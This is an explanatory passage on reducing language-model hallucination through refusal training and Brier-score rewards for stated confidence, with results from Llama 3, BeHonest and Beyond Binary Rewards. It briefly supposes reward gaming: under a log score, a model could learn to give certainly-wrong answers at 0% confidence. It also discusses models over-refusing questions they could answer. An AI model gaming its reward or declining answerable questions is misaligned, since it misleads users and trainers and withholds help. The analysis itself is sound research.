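A separate objection comes from a proof in computability theory by Xu and colleagues (2024), described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. They give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it would be of little use as a chatbot.

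The two results are compatible. No system can answer everything correctly, but a system that declines often enough can avoid false answers. In a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. In practice, it is hard to do this without losing a large share of the right answers.

### Training refusals where the model fails

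Meta used a fairly direct method for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Ask Llama 3 the question several times without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers against the passage.
5. Have it also judge how informative the answers are.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, and add it to the training data.

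In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy demonstrated a simplified version of this procedure by asking Mistral 7B about the ice hockey player Dominik Hašek. He had ChatGPT write the questions and answers from a paragraph about Hašek. Mistral always named Hašek's team correctly, so that question needs no refusal. It got his number of Stanley Cups wrong every time, so a developer would add that question to the training data with an answer such as "I'm sorry, I don't know". Another model can grade the answers by comparing them with the paragraph, so no human has to.

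This method places refusals based on the model's own performance, which avoids the main fault of ordinary example answers. It also teaches a finer distinction than familiarity, because both questions are about Hašek. But it labels each question separately, even when two questions depend on the same fact. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son. With such a pair, this method could train a model to decline the second question even though it can state the same fact when asked the first.

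The selection rule also leaves out questions that a model gets right only occasionally. If the model answers a question correctly once in five attempts, it isn't consistently wrong, so the training data includes no refusal for that question, even though a user who asks once will probably get a false answer. A looser rule would catch more of these errors but would also teach the model to decline questions it could sometimes answer.

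Karpathy said that adding such examples "roughly fixes the issue". *BeHonest* (2024) measured something more modest when it tested how often models refused questions they couldn't answer and how often they answered questions they could:

| Model | Refused unknown questions | Answered known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.4% | 90.5% |
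| Llama 3 70B | 48.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 95.5% |

The Llama 3 models refused more of the unknown questions than Llama 2 models of similar size, without refusing more of the known ones. Good refusal training should have this effect, but even the larger Llama 3 model tried to answer about half of the unknown questions. The two generations also differ in other ways, including their pre-training data, so the improvement can't be credited to this procedure alone. *BeHonest* came out a month before Meta's paper, and the versions it tested may not have been trained exactly as Meta's paper describes.

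### Rewarding an honest number

A refusal is all or nothing. Developers can instead train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and let the user or another program decide what to do with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this by adding a Brier term to the usual reward for correct answers. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

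R = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The slope of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q). This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² increases with p, the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and the honesty term doesn't favor a worse one.

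If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.09 when it states 30% confidence and −0.33 when it states 95%. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.30 in both cases, so training would not favor the honest figure.

Some proper scoring rules would not work here. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An absurd answer given with 0% confidence would earn more, at 0. The model could then learn to give answers that are certainly wrong and state 0% confidence in them.

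Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and in two thirds of cases the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs that it depended on. They trained one copy with the new reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. They then tested both on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For the copy rewarded only for correctness, they also tried getting the confidence from three other sources:

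| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, second model trained on graded answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
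| Correctness only, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness and Brier term, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two copies began as the same model and differed mainly in their reward, so the result supports the view that incentives matter. The argument about test scores lacks this kind of experiment. Part of the difference in calibration could come from practice, however, because the copy trained only for correctness never had to state a confidence until the researchers tested it.

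Compared with the base model, training with the Brier term improved calibration on the six sets covering other subjects, while training for correctness alone made it worse. But the model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of 0.21 on these sets, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Its average Brier score was also 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%.

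Damani and colleagues also trained models on mathematics problems. The best calibrated version first learned to analyse its own uncertainty from 500 worked examples written by DeepSeek-R1. But its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because training on the examples made it forget some of what it had learned before. A version trained without them kept its accuracy on other subjects and was still about as well calibrated there as the alternatives, or better. Teaching a model to discuss its doubts can therefore reduce its accuracy on other subjects, even when training with the reward alone does not.

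### A connection to an old signal, or a new one?

Training a model to say it does not know could work by connecting an existing signal of uncertainty to the model's words, as Karpathy suggests, but it could also create a new signal. For example, the model might learn that it should usually decline questions about exact dates in minor biographies.

The HotpotQA results offer some evidence that the training used information the model already had. In the copy rewarded only for correctness, the probability the model assigned to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The Brier-trained copy's stated confidence reached 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the other copy's answer probabilities. On this test, the Brier term seems mainly to have taught the model to state its confidence in a usable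 way.

On the other sets, however, the trained confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.68, while nothing the researchers extracted from the other copy exceeded 0.60. The Brier-trained copy may have learned a new way to assess its answers, perhaps by reasoning about them in writing before giving a number. It's also possible that both copies had the information and the probe missed it, since the probe was linear and used only the last layer.

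When a HotpotQA prompt is missing a paragraph, the model can detect this from the text. Learning to lower its confidence in that case is useful, but it's different from detecting that a fact is missing from memory.

Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly:

- **Find the signal first.** They could locate a direction that predicts errors in the model before refusal training, then remove that direction afterwards. If the model stops declining the right questions but otherwise works normally, the training had connected an existing signal. The finding that a direction from Gemma's base model affects refusals in the assistant is evidence of this kind, though that direction mostly reflects familiar names.
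- **Swap the labels.** They could train one copy to decline the questions it gets wrong, and another to decline the same number of questions that a different model gets wrong. If both copies become equally good at declining their own errors, they have probably learned which questions are hard in general. If the first does better, its training used something specific to its own knowledge.
- **Change the subject.** They could train refusals on sport alone and test them on chemistry. Success after a few hundred examples would suggest a signal that already covered both subjects, while a need for new examples in every subject would suggest separate rules.

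The last test is the easiest to run and to misread. An existing signal may differ between subjects, as many probes do, while a new rule such as "decline when the name is unusual" could transfer very well. Removing a direction is also hard to interpret, because a model may hold the same information in several places and could still refuse after one of them is removed. A convincing case would combine these tests and use pairs of questions like Karpathy's two about Hašek, where the subject is equally familiar but the model knows only one answer.
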